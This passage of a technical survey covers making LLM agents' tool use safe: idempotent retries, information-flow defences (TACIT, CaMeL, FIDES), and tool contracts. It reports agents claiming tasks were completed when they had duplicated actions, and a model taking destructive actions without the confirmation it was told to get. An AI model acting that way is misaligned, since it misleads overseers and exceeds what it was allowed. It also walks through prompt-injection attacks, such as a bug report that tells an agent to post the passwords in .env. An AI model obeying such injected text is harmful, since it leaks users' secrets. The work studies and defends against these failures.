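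The agent, which used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, had two tasks. One was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice. The baseline agent was prompted to retry failed calls without checking anything. The second agent had a wrapper around its tools. After an unclear result, the wrapper checked whether the postcondition already held. If it did not, the wrapper retried at most once, with an idempotency key. Each combination of task, fault level and agent was run 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

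| Highest fault level | Baseline | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Customer task: success | 64% | 100% |
| Customer task: runs with a repeated action | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice task: success | 96% | 100% |
| Invoice task: runs with a repeated action | 76% | 20% |

In the invoice task, the baseline almost always reached the right final state but repeated an action in three quarters of its runs. Grading only the final state would have missed the repeated actions, just as it missed the calculator that first showed a wrong number. The postcondition that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues print for the customer task has the same gap, because it checks the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages.

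In a separate comparison on the customer task, a wrapper that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, against 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the baseline. Checking seems to have mattered more than retrying, which gives faults another chance to occur. But the experiment tested only one model on two tasks. Because its baseline was instructed to retry blindly, the results show how much the wrapper improves on blind retries but give little evidence of how often agents retry blindly without that instruction.

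Li's study is much larger, with 25,930 runs across nine models, including several of the strongest available in September 2026. The agents worked with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li instructed them to make every action happen exactly once and did not tell them to retry blindly. Li then graded each run against a ledger of everything the services had actually done.

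When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. Even the strongest models produced a duplicate in 56% of runs when the first request was still in transit, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. In 297 late-request runs, the agent resent the request within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those runs ended with a duplicate.

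All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the delay given in the tool's documentation, which is how long a completed action takes to appear in a search. That delay doesn't account for how long a request can be in transit.

Agents did better with tools that gave them no way to check the result of a request. Among the strongest models, duplicates occurred in 13% of faulty runs when the agent could not look up the result and in roughly 30% when it could. Agents without a lookup usually asked a simulated human operator, while agents with one trusted its answer, which could not include a request still in transit.

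Li then changed the tools so that every action that is unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. For four of the models, the share of runs with a duplicate changed as follows:

| Fault | Keys for few actions | Keys for all such actions |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is lost | 9% | 4% |
| The server reports an error after acting | 21% | 6% |
| The request is still in transit | 61% | 9% |
| The server completes half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
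| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents supplied keys in 98% of runs with a fault. No duplicates occurred in the 432 late-request cases in which an agent retried with its original key. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key, and from two that made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. A harness could prevent both errors by choosing the key itself and keeping it fixed for each intended action.

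Li also tested whether waiting could replace keys, using a harness that delayed its check. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs, and runs averaged 50 simulated minutes. With keys for all such actions and a harness that attached them automatically, 94% of runs gave the right result, in a minute and a half.

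Other changes to the harness made results worse. Many software libraries automatically resend a request that times out, without notifying the program that called them. Adding this behaviour cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Another harness included a notice that it would check before any identical retry. One of the strongest models then asked the operator less often, and its rate of duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness's check could not detect requests in transit either.

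The services were simulated and the exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose, but the impossibility proof does not depend on the simulations or the delays. The agents' final reports are a further problem for anyone supervising them, because in 90% of the runs in which an agent had duplicated something, it reported the task as completed.

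## How can a specification stop data from leaking between tools?

Suppose an agent answers bug reports in a public software project. It has permission to read the project's files, so that it can quote the relevant code, and to post comments under the reports. One of the files, .env, contains passwords. The agent could read .env and post its contents, which would publish the passwords even though its permissions allow each call.

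An attacker can cause such a leak without any access to the agent. In an example from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a bug report ends with a few lines instructing the agent to read .env and post its contents. The model receives the whole report as one piece of text and may follow those instructions. Security researchers call it a *prompt injection* when a model takes in text as data but obeys it as an instruction.

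Checking each call separately doesn't prevent the leak. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sandbox doesn't either, because both calls stay within its limits. An Allowed condition that bans posting after a read of .env, like the earlier one for the payroll file, would prevent the leak, but it would also block harmless comments for the rest of the run. To permit them, a specification has to distinguish comments that depend on the passwords from those that don't.

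### Comparing two runs

*Noninterference* is the requirement that changing secret inputs changes nothing an outsider can observe. For example, two runs of the agent's program might have the same bug report and the same random choices by the model, but different passwords in .env, "apple7" and "tiger2". If the posted comments differ, they reveal something about the password. Noninterference here requires the comments to be the same for any two versions of .env.

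- A program that posts the password violates noninterference.
- A program that posts "yes" if the password starts with a, and "no" otherwise, also violates it, although neither comment contains any part of the password.
- A program that multiplies the password's length by zero and posts the result satisfies it, because it posts 0 in every run.

No condition on single traces can express this requirement. To see why, suppose that the secret is a single digit, 0 or 1, and consider three programs that read it and then post a digit:

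| Program | Trace if the secret is 0 | Trace if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always post 0 | ⟨read → 0, post(0)⟩ | ⟨read → 1, post(0)⟩ |
| Always post 1 | ⟨read → 0, post(1)⟩ | ⟨read → 1, post(1)⟩ |
| Post the secret | ⟨read → 0, post(0)⟩ | ⟨read → 1, post(1)⟩ |

"Always post 0" and "always post 1" satisfy noninterference, so the condition should accept both programs, which requires accepting all four traces in their rows. Those four include both traces of "post the secret", so the condition also accepts the leak. A stricter condition that rejects the leak also rejects at least one harmless program, as the ban on posting after a read does.

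Clarkson and Schneider called requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. A property, in Alpern and Schneider's sense, is a set of executions, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. A program satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its executions is a member of that hyperproperty.

Some extensions of Hoare logic support proofs about two runs of a program at once, but a monitor has access only to the current run. To test noninterference directly, a harness would have to repeat the run with every other possible password and compare the comments.

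### Following the data

A more practical method is to track where data comes from. The harness labels the contents of .env as secret, as well as any value that the program computes from a secret value. The rule "never post a value labelled secret" is a condition on a single run, so a monitor can check it before each post. Labels also distinguish runs that look identical in a plain trace. A program that always posts 1 and a program that posts a secret whose value is 1 both perform post(1), but the 1 is labelled secret only in the second program.

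This method only approximates noninterference. It blocks the harmless program that posts the password's length times zero. It also misses the program that posts "yes" or "no", because these words come from the program's own text and have no label. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) say such label tracking can enforce a combination of safety properties and *explicit secrecy*, which covers copying secret data but not what a program reveals through its choices. They consider this sufficient against most practical prompt injections.

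### Capabilities in types

Odersky and colleagues deal with both copying and choices by checking the program before it runs. In their system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), the model writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time, and a server compiles and runs them.

These programs can affect the outside world only through capabilities. A *capability* is an unforgeable value that a program must have to perform a given effect. For example, to write to a file, a program needs an object that represents that file. Unlike an I/O permission, a capability exists in the running program, which can use it any number of times.

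An experimental feature of Scala, *capture checking*, records in a value's type which capabilities the value can use. If f is a file, the function that writes a string s to f has the type

String ->{f} Unit

It takes a string, returns no useful result (Unit), and may use f. The part in braces is the *capture set*. A function of type String -> Unit has an empty capture set, and Odersky and colleagues call such a function *pure*. It can compute with its argument, but it can't write a file, send a message or print anything.

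TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When a program reads a file from a folder that the user has marked as secret, it gets a container of type Classified[String] instead of an ordinary string. The agent's code cannot open the container, but it can call the container's map method, which accepts only a pure function, applies it to the contents, and puts the result in a new Classified container.

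The following program contains one permitted use of a secret key and one forbidden use:

```
requestFileSystem("project") {
  val notes = access("project/notes.txt")
  val key = readClassified("project/secrets/key.txt")

  key.map(k => k.length)         // accepted
  key.map(k => notes.write(k))   // rejected
}
```

The function in the accepted line computes the key's length. Its type is `String -> Int`, with an empty capture set, and the result is a `Classified[Int]`, so the agent doesn't learn the length. The program may read the key and write to the notes, but it may not write the key to the notes. The function in the rejected line has type `String ->{notes} Unit`, but `map` requires a pure function. The compiler reports that `notes` cannot be in the empty capture set, and none of the program runs until the model corrects the line.

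The compiler would also reject a function that writes "yes" or "no" to the notes depending on the key's first letter, because this function uses notes too. More generally, if two runs differ only in the key, the code outside map takes the same steps in both, because it has only a closed container. The code inside map has the key but cannot affect anything outside. This argument does not cover hidden channels, such as the time a computation takes.

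### Access that ends with a block

In the example, requestFileSystem gives the program access to one folder, and only until the closing brace. If the program names a path outside the folder, TACIT stops it at run time. The program also can't keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later. The compiler rejects such a function because its capture set would name a capability that doesn't exist outside the block. Calling requestFileSystem requires a capability, so a pure function can't use it to open a folder. Similar blocks give access to a fixed list of websites or external commands.

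Agents often have to process secret text as well as move it. TACIT therefore offers a second language model, which runs locally and is trusted by the user. It takes a Classified string and returns another. Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that compares confidential contracts. Its program reads the contracts, computes the differences with a pure function, has the trusted model summarize the differences, and writes the summary to a file. If the program prints a Classified value, the user's terminal shows the contents, but the model that wrote the program receives only the word "Classified" and some asterisks.

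### Safe mode and what TACIT trusts

Ordinary Scala has features that could bypass these protections. For example, a programmer can use a type cast to declare an impure function pure. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a *safe mode*, which forbids unchecked casts and pattern matches, annotations that switch checks off, and reflection (inspecting and calling code by name at run time). The code must also pass capture checking and a check for missing values, and it may use global objects and functions only if they are safe.

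Library authors can exempt a module from these rules by marking it as safe, but they then have to make sure that it is safe. Safe mode allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program. A program could use them to reveal a secret by failing for some keys and not for others, so TACIT catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which a Classified container can hold.

Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the compiled code, and the local model, but not the cloud model that writes the programs, which they assume may cooperate fully with an attacker. The user's request may also be hostile. A prompt injection can still change what the agent tries to do, but the resulting program has to pass the same compiler.

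Odersky and colleagues concede several limits. An agent can give wrong answers without leaking anything. An external command runs outside Scala, where the type system cannot control it, so protection depends on which commands are permitted. Machine-checked proofs exist for the type system on which capture checking is based, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees.

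### How agents did with TACIT

For their main security test, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. Another 11 trials consisted of malicious requests from the user, such as a request to list all passwords or a message from a supposed administrator. They ran every trial twice, once with the secrets in Classified containers and once with the secrets as ordinary strings.

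| Model and mode | Injection trials without a leak | Malicious requests without a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Classified | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary strings | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, Classified | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, ordinary strings | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 88.3% |

The design should produce perfect security scores, so achieving them mainly shows that the implementation had no obvious holes. The rows with ordinary strings show how much security depends on the model when nothing else protects the secrets. Sonnet completed fewer tasks in that mode partly because it often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection. Odersky and colleagues suspect this is an artifact of their setup, so the higher completion rate with containers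 is weak evidence that the containers help.

Agents performed about as well writing Scala as they did calling tools. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala, and at most 8% of the programs needed another attempt after an error. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. Setting up TACIT takes about 1,000 lines of reusable Scala, plus a description of the tools for each new domain.

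### Calling code that nobody has checked

A checked program may have to call another company's plug-in without access to its code. *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that such a call cannot have a particular effect. The only assumption is that the unknown code cannot forge references to objects or read another module's private data.

In their example, a shop sells an item to a buyer. Anyone with access to the shop's account can pay money in, but withdrawing money also requires the account's key. The shop runs

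buyer.pay(account, price)

and sends the item only if the balance has gone up by the price. The buyer's pay method could do anything, including calling the shop's own public methods. Can the shop be sure that it won't have less money afterwards?

A specification can prevent a leak if the buyer has no way to reach the key. Drossopoulou and colleagues call the key *protected from* an object if the key isn't that object and no external object reachable from that object holds a direct reference to the key. They call the key *protected* during a call if no external object reachable from the call holds a direct reference to the key and the call doesn't pass the key to external code as an argument.

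The module with the shop and its accounts then promises, for every account a and every number b, to preserve

protected(a.key) ∧ a.balance ≥ b

This is a *scoped invariant*. If it holds at some moment while external code is running, it holds at every later such moment until the current call returns. After that, it may fail. The account's owner has the key and should be able to withdraw money, so a promise that the balance never falls would make the account useless.

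Proving the invariant requires checking every public method of the module. Suppose that transfer moves money only if the caller supplies the right key, but another method, set, lets anyone replace the key. The buyer can then set a new key and use it to empty the account. The module is unsafe even though the check in transfer is correct, so the proof fails at set. It succeeds if set requires the old key before replacing it.

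A triple can't express a promise about moments during a call, so Drossopoulou and colleagues add a fourth part:

{P} c {Q} ‖ {M}

The *mid-condition* M must hold whenever external code is running during c. It resembles the crash condition of a file system.

With the invariant proved, the rule for external calls gives

{account.key is protected from buyer, account and price ∧ account.balance ≥ b}

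buyer.pay(account, price)

{account.balance ≥ b}

The precondition lists the buyer, the account and the price because the unknown code can reach only these three and the objects reachable from them. The key is protected from the buyer by assumption. It is protected from the account because the account leads only to the module's own objects and plain numbers, and from the price because a number doesn't refer to any object. The shop may well have a reference to another customer who has the key, but it doesn't pass that customer to the buyer.

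Drossopoulou and colleagues proved their logic sound for a small language without concurrency, inheritance or exceptions. They also used Coq to check a proof that a safe version of the module leaks no keys and preserves the balance. Their logic tracks references to objects, not information in general. It shows that the buyer can't withdraw money, but not that the buyer learns nothing about the balance. The same reasoning could apply to a harness that gives a plug-in an object for drafting emails but no way to reach the object for sending them.

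### Labels at run time: CaMeL

Most agents don't write Scala, and their tools don't come with capture sets or invariants. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, instead attach labels to data and check them while the agent runs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 survey of such defences, describes careful design of the surrounding system as a way to keep an agent secure even if its model is vulnerable.

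CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is based on the *Dual LLM pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023. In this pattern, one model plans the work and a second, *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the quarantined model to extract information from text, and tracks where every value came from.

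Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the latest email and send the summary to the manager. The program fixes the order of the steps and the recipient before the agent opens the email. An injection in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the mailbox to a stranger. If the program instead takes the recipient's address from the email, the address has a label that shows its source, and a policy can block the call.

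AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents on office work, banking, travel and Slack messages while attackers place injections in the data. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure there than simpler defences, such as marking untrusted text or limiting the available tools, and its cost in completed tasks was comparatively modest. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on the same benchmark with two of the models from CaMeL's evaluation and compared the share of tasks completed:

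| Domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini-high | TACIT, o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. In TACIT's case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation of another one. The policy permitted this, but the benchmark counted it as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues describe the completion rates as comparable, but CaMeL completed far more of the workspace and Slack tasks than TACIT when both used o4-mini-high. With Gemini, CaMeL completed almost none of the travel tasks.

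They also criticize CaMeL because its programs cannot define their own functions and because it stops tracking a value's label once the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* addresses another problem in systems where several agents work together, where an injection that one agent reads in a database passes to the next.

### Labels on the conversation: FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the previous result. It labels the conversation as well as individual values. Each label records the data's *confidentiality*, meaning who may see it, and its *integrity*, meaning whether an attacker could have written it.

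When FIDES combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Secret and public data together are secret, and trusted and untrusted data together are untrusted. A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. If Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

Nobody can tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's next request, so FIDES has to assume that all of them did. After the model has read a stranger's email, everything it proposes counts as untrusted, and a policy can forbid it to send money or delete files. Similarly, if the model posts "yes" or "no" depending on a password it has read, the post counts as secret even though it doesn't contain the password. But a single untrusted email could then block the rest of the job.

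FIDES can store a tool's result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer are correct whatever the data contains. Copying a file to a backup folder is data independent, so the model can do it using only hidden variables. "Do whatever is due today on my to-do list" is data dependent, because the correct calls depend on the list's contents.

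When a task depends on what a variable contains, FIDES can have a quarantined model inspect the variable and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An injection can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain new instructions. A policy may therefore allow the planning model to see the answer even when it isn't allowed to see the full text.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding text alone was not enough. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the checks, hiding and inspecting data reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones might handle the variables better.

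Unlike TACIT, FIDES trusts the user's messages and treats them as public. Costa and colleagues also point out that a public web search can have effects that outsiders see. A query that contains a password leaks it even if the tool only reads data.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to its Agent Framework, a software library for building agents. Microsoft's example is the agent that answers bug reports. With the option for hiding untrusted text switched off, the attack goes as follows:

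1. The agent reads the bug report. The conversation is now untrusted but still public.
2. The model follows the injected lines and reads .env. The framework allows this, and the conversation is now private as well.
3. The model tries to post the passwords. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call before it runs.

If the injected lines had told the agent to overwrite a file, the framework would also have blocked that call, because the file-writing tool does not accept untrusted data. In both cases, the developer can have the framework request a person's approval instead of blocking the call. The guarantee then depends on that person, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who see many such requests tire of checking them.

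By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and passes them to a quarantined model. This adds the cost of a second model, and the agent has to work from summaries. If the developer turns hiding off, the conversation stays untrusted after the first bug report, and the agent can't use its protected tools for the rest of the run unless the developer removes the report.

Tool developers assign the labels. Microsoft notes that the framework treats data without a label as trusted and public. If the developer of read_file forgets to mark its results as private, the agent can read .env and post its contents without violating any policy.

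## How can tool contracts say what an agent may do?

Labels restrict where data may go, but many limits on an agent follow from its current job. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the files in /work/contracts, write a summary to /work/summary.md, and email the summary once to a colleague, Dana, at dana@example.com. The request implies that the agent shouldn't email anyone else, email Dana twice, or send her text that differs from the file. The user is unlikely to spell out these prohibitions, but tool contracts can state them exactly.

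### A policy with four kinds of clause

The agent has three tools. read_folder(p) returns the text of every file in the folder p, write_file(p, m) makes m the contents of the file p, and send_email(r, m) sends the text m to the address r. As before, H is the trace of the calls so far. The policy has four kinds of clause:

| Kind | Clause |
|---|---|
| Arguments | The agent may read only /work/contracts, write only to /work/summary.md and email only dana@example.com. |
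| Order | The agent may write only if H contains a read of the contracts. |
| Count | The agent may send an email only if H contains no email. |
| Agreement | The agent may email the text m only if the last write in H wrote m. |

For send_email, three of these clauses combine into one condition. Allowed(H, send_email(r, m)) means

r = dana@example.com ∧ H contains no send_email ∧ the last write_file in H wrote m

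As in the general rule for external actions, this condition is the tool's precondition, and the postcondition adds the call to the trace.

The policy needs no separate clause requiring the write to come before the email, because the agreement clause fails if H contains no write. Instead of counting emails, the policy could give the agent a single I/O permission, which the first email uses up.

Now let T be the text of the summary, and suppose that the model proposes six calls:

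| Call | Runs? | Why not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. write_file("/work/contracts/summary.md", "Draft") | No | Arguments: the path is wrong. Order: the agent has not read the contracts. |
| 2. read_folder("/work/contracts") | Yes | |
| 3. write_file("/work/summary.md", T) | Yes | |
| 4. send_email("dana@example.com", T ++ "Please sign today.") | No | Agreement: the last sentence is not in the file. |
| 5. send_email("dana@example.com", T) | Yes | |
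| 6. send_email("dana@example.com", T) | No | Count: H already contains an email. |

The harness doesn't run the calls it refuses, so H doesn't contain them. After the sixth proposal, H consists of calls 2, 3 and 5. If the harness had added call 4 to H, the count clause would have blocked call 5, and Dana would have received nothing. A call that ran and timed out belongs in H, because the email may have been sent.

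The agreement clause would also reject an email that begins with "Dear Dana". If the user wants a greeting, the clause can require m to be a fixed greeting followed by the text of the last write.

### Which state the clauses describe

The clause on arguments refers only to the proposed call. The other three refer to the history, which the harness can record itself. None of the four clauses refers to the current contents of the files. If a colleague edits /work/summary.md between calls 3 and 5, the agreement clause still lets the agent send T, although the file now contains something else. If someone adds a contract to the folder after call 2, the agent may write a summary that omits it, because H still contains a read of the contracts.

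To guarantee that Dana gets what is in the file, the clause would have to compare m with the file's contents at the moment of the call. This condition is closer to what the user probably wants, but it's harder to enforce because the harness has to inspect the file and keep other processes from changing it between the check and the email. To enforce a condition on the history, the harness only has to keep its own record complete.

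### ToolGate: a record of verified results

*ToolGate*, which writes its tool contracts as Hoare triples, checks them against a record of what the system has learned so far. This *symbolic state*, S, is a set of entries, each with a key, a value and a type. At the start, it contains what the user's request provides, for example a city and a date. A tool's contract {P} t {Q} has a precondition P, which is a condition on S, and a postcondition Q, which is a condition on S and the result that the tool returns. A tool call then takes four steps:

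1. The model describes what it needs, and a search finds up to ten candidate tools.
2. ToolGate drops the candidates whose precondition is false in S.
3. It chooses one of the remaining tools, generates the arguments and runs the tool.
4. If the result is well formed and satisfies Q, ToolGate adds it to S. Otherwise, it discards the result, leaves S unchanged and tries another candidate.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the weather in New York. The first tool returns the temperature and the sky conditions, but its postcondition also requires the humidity, so S stays the same. The second tool returns all three, and S gains the new values.

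This design can express two of the four clauses. For the order clause, the precondition of write_file can require that S contain the text of the contracts. For the count clause, the precondition of send_email can require that S contain no entry for an email. The design can't express the clauses on arguments and agreement, because they require the precondition of send_email to refer to the proposed address or text. P is a condition on S alone, and ToolGate's algorithm generates the arguments only after checking P. Checking the contract after step 3's arguments are known, but before the tool runs, would fix this.

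The last step is a more serious problem for external effects. Suppose the mail service sends the email, but its reply lacks a message number that Q requires. ToolGate discards the reply, so S contains no entry for the email. If a second mail tool is among the candidates, ToolGate tries that one, and Dana gets the email twice. Asking two weather services the same question does no harm, but for an email, the record has to change when the harness makes the call, regardless of the reply.

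*ToolGate* states a soundness theorem and sketches its proof. If every accepted result leads to a consistent symbolic state, and the first state satisfies a chosen invariant that the updates preserve, then every later state satisfies it too. The theorem applies only to S, so it guarantees nothing about what has happened in Dana's mailbox.

The experiments measure how many tasks agents complete, not whether they stay within their permissions. One benchmark, MCP-Universe, consists of tasks on working tool servers. With GPT-5.2, the average success rates in three of its areas (navigation, code repositories and finance) were:

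| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| ToolGate without precondition checks | 52.5% |
| ToolGate without postcondition checks | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the strongest alternative tested | 51.5% |

The three areas have only 118 tasks in total, so the lead over ToolChain* is six or seven tasks. ToolGate's lead depends on its checks, since removing both kinds lowers its average by 19.4 points, to well below that of ToolChain*. Across MCP-Universe, the checks rejected 29.4% of calls. Precondition checks rejected 17.6% of calls, often because the model had invented a value such as a file ID. Postcondition checks rejected the other 11.8%, most often because the result was empty. About two fifths of the rejections therefore came after the tool had run, too late to prevent an effect.

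### Proof-Carrying Contracts: a constraint at every moment

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi start from what must remain true, such as "nobody but Dana has received the summary", and derive from it the conditions each call must satisfy. They define a tool as a set of possible inputs, a routine that does the work, and a model of its effects. The model is a relation D(i, s, s′), which holds if a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through state s′ at any point, including the beginning and end.

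The contract itself includes a constraint C, which every state must satisfy while the contract is in force, and a *view*, the part of the state that the agent can see. To make a call with the input i, the agent must prove the following *obligation* for every state s that satisfies C and gives the agent its current view:

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′.
- Every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) holds satisfies C.

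A program called the Airlock forms this statement, checks the agent's proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent writes its proofs in Lean, proof software similar to Coq, and can use any automated help in finding them. If a proof fails, the agent receives an error message and can try another proof or another call.

The second condition applies at every moment of the call, as a crash condition does for a disk. The first condition is needed because the second is trivially true if D admits no states. Without the first, the agent could make exactly those calls that the model doesn't cover.

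For emails, uploads and messages to other agents, the state can contain a history of disclosures. Ciliberto and colleagues let Sent(s) be the set of all pairs of a document and a recipient such that the recipient has received some or all of the document. Their model for sending the document d to the recipient r is

Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′) ⊆ Sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)}

The call may add the pair (d, r), and nothing else changes. The model covers the moment before the email leaves as well as a partial disclosure, and a failed delivery doesn't remove a pair. Now let C require that Sent(s) contain only pairs from a fixed set, Permitted. Since C holds before the call and the call can add only (d, r), the obligation reduces to

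(d, r) ∈ Permitted

If Permitted contains every pair whose recipient is Dana, this is the email part of the clause on arguments.

The other clauses on the email need more history in the state. A second email with the same text leaves the set Sent unchanged, so a constraint on Sent can't express the count clause. Instead, we can add a counter, emails, that each call to send_email may increase by one, and let C require emails ≤ 1. If the counter is 0 before a call, it will be 0 or 1 during the call, and C holds either way. If it is 1 before the call, it may become 2, so there is no proof that C will hold. If the first attempt times out and the agent can't see whether the counter is 0 or 1, the Airlock doesn't allow a second attempt, because the obligation covers every state the agent can't rule out, including the one in which the email was sent.

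For order and agreement, we can restrict a tool by a precondition Pre. The restricted tool has the same routine, but its model is

D′(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)

If Pre is false, D′ admits no states, and the first condition of the obligation fails. For write_file, Pre requires the agent to have read the contracts. For send_email, Pre requires d to equal written(s), the text last written to /work/summary.md.

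If agreement were part of the constraint C, every text that Dana has received would have to equal written(s) at all times, so the agent couldn't change the summary after sending it. The precondition and the agreement clause of the original policy both allow such a change. The user has to decide whether the file should keep matching the email.

### What the proofs cover

The main theorem of Ciliberto and colleagues states that C holds at every moment from the start of the contract to its end, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. It rests on four assumptions:

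- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
- Each tool's model includes every state that can occur during a call, including changes that other people or programs cause.
- The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and its own actions between calls preserve C.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

Because finding and checking a proof takes time, the state may change before the call runs. The agent can therefore prove a stronger obligation that also covers the states that may arise within n of the Airlock's own steps. If the proof takes longer than that, the agent must start again from a newer view.

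A second theorem extends the guarantee from the recorded state to the world. It requires *fidelity*, meaning the record remains a valid description of the world, and *adequacy*, meaning every world that a compliant record describes is safe. Fidelity would fail if Dana could receive the summary through a mail account the record doesn't cover. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend running the agent in a sandbox so that it can affect what the contract protects only through the Airlock's tools.

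Their method can also tie a reward to finishing the job. A tool called settle pays for the work, and its precondition is the contract's goal. In the summary task, the goal would be that the agent has sent Dana the text in written(s). An agent that makes no calls satisfies all four clauses of the policy, but it can't prove this goal, so it doesn't get paid.

For the summary task, the proofs are simple comparisons. The method is more useful when a tool's effects are uncertain. In Ciliberto and colleagues' running example, a travel agency's agent may commit at most €2,000 of a family's money, including fees. The contract doesn't limit individual payments. The agent chooses each amount and proves that the payment and its possible fees fit within the remaining budget.

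The paper includes a sample session, as an illustration rather than an experiment, in which an email tells the agent to send a passport to an unapproved address and the Airlock rejects the call. Ciliberto and colleagues provide a version of their theory that Lean can check, but leave it to later work to measure how often agents find the proofs in time, what this costs and how much useful work gets done.

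### Effect classes and footprints

Writing an effect model for every tool takes work. Kovalenko and Redchych ask for much less: one of four effect classes, a flag for idempotency and a list of the resources that the tool reads and writes. The class of a tool determines a rule for using it:

| Class | What a call does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
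| Read | Reads the state without changing it | Don't repeat it unless something has changed the state |
| Write | Makes a change that a later call can correct | First read what it changes |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

Kovalenko and Redchych classify tools by their consequences. In the summary task, read_folder is a read, write_file is a write and send_email is destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because nobody can undo its effect once Dana has read it.

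The list of resources is called a *footprint*. Its entries can depend on the call's arguments. For example, a tool that changes a calendar event reads and writes `event:{event_id}`, while a search reads `event:*`, meaning all events. A program can compare footprints to determine whether two calls interfere and whether an agent has read a resource before changing it.

A trace is *effect-safe* if the user has confirmed every destructive call, and the agent has repeated no write that isn't idempotent and has read the relevant state before every write. A program can check this without a human or another model. Unlike the four clauses of the summary policy, these rules work for both a calendar and an online shop.

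But these rules don't restrict the agent to the user's job. They don't specify a recipient, so they permit an email to anyone once the user has confirmed it. The read-before-write rule covers the old contents of /work/summary.md, not the contracts. And no rule compares the email with the file.

Kovalenko and Redchych tested small language models in an office simulation, with a system prompt that told the models to ask before any irreversible action. The original Qwen3-4B still made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training on correct traces, it made none on the same tasks. In an online shop with tools it hadn't seen in training, the trained model was much less reliable at asking for confirmation, because it had associated asking with the names of particular tools. Adding the effect class to the tool descriptions helped only a little. The declarations are therefore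 more reliable when a program enforces them than when the model only reads them.

### Annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol has a similar set of labels. A server can mark each tool it offers as read-only, destructive, idempotent or open-world. An open-world tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does. These labels are hints, and the protocol does not guarantee that a tool behaves as its server claims. If a harness skips its usual checks for every tool marked read-only, a server can get a tool that deletes files past those checks by labelling it read-only.

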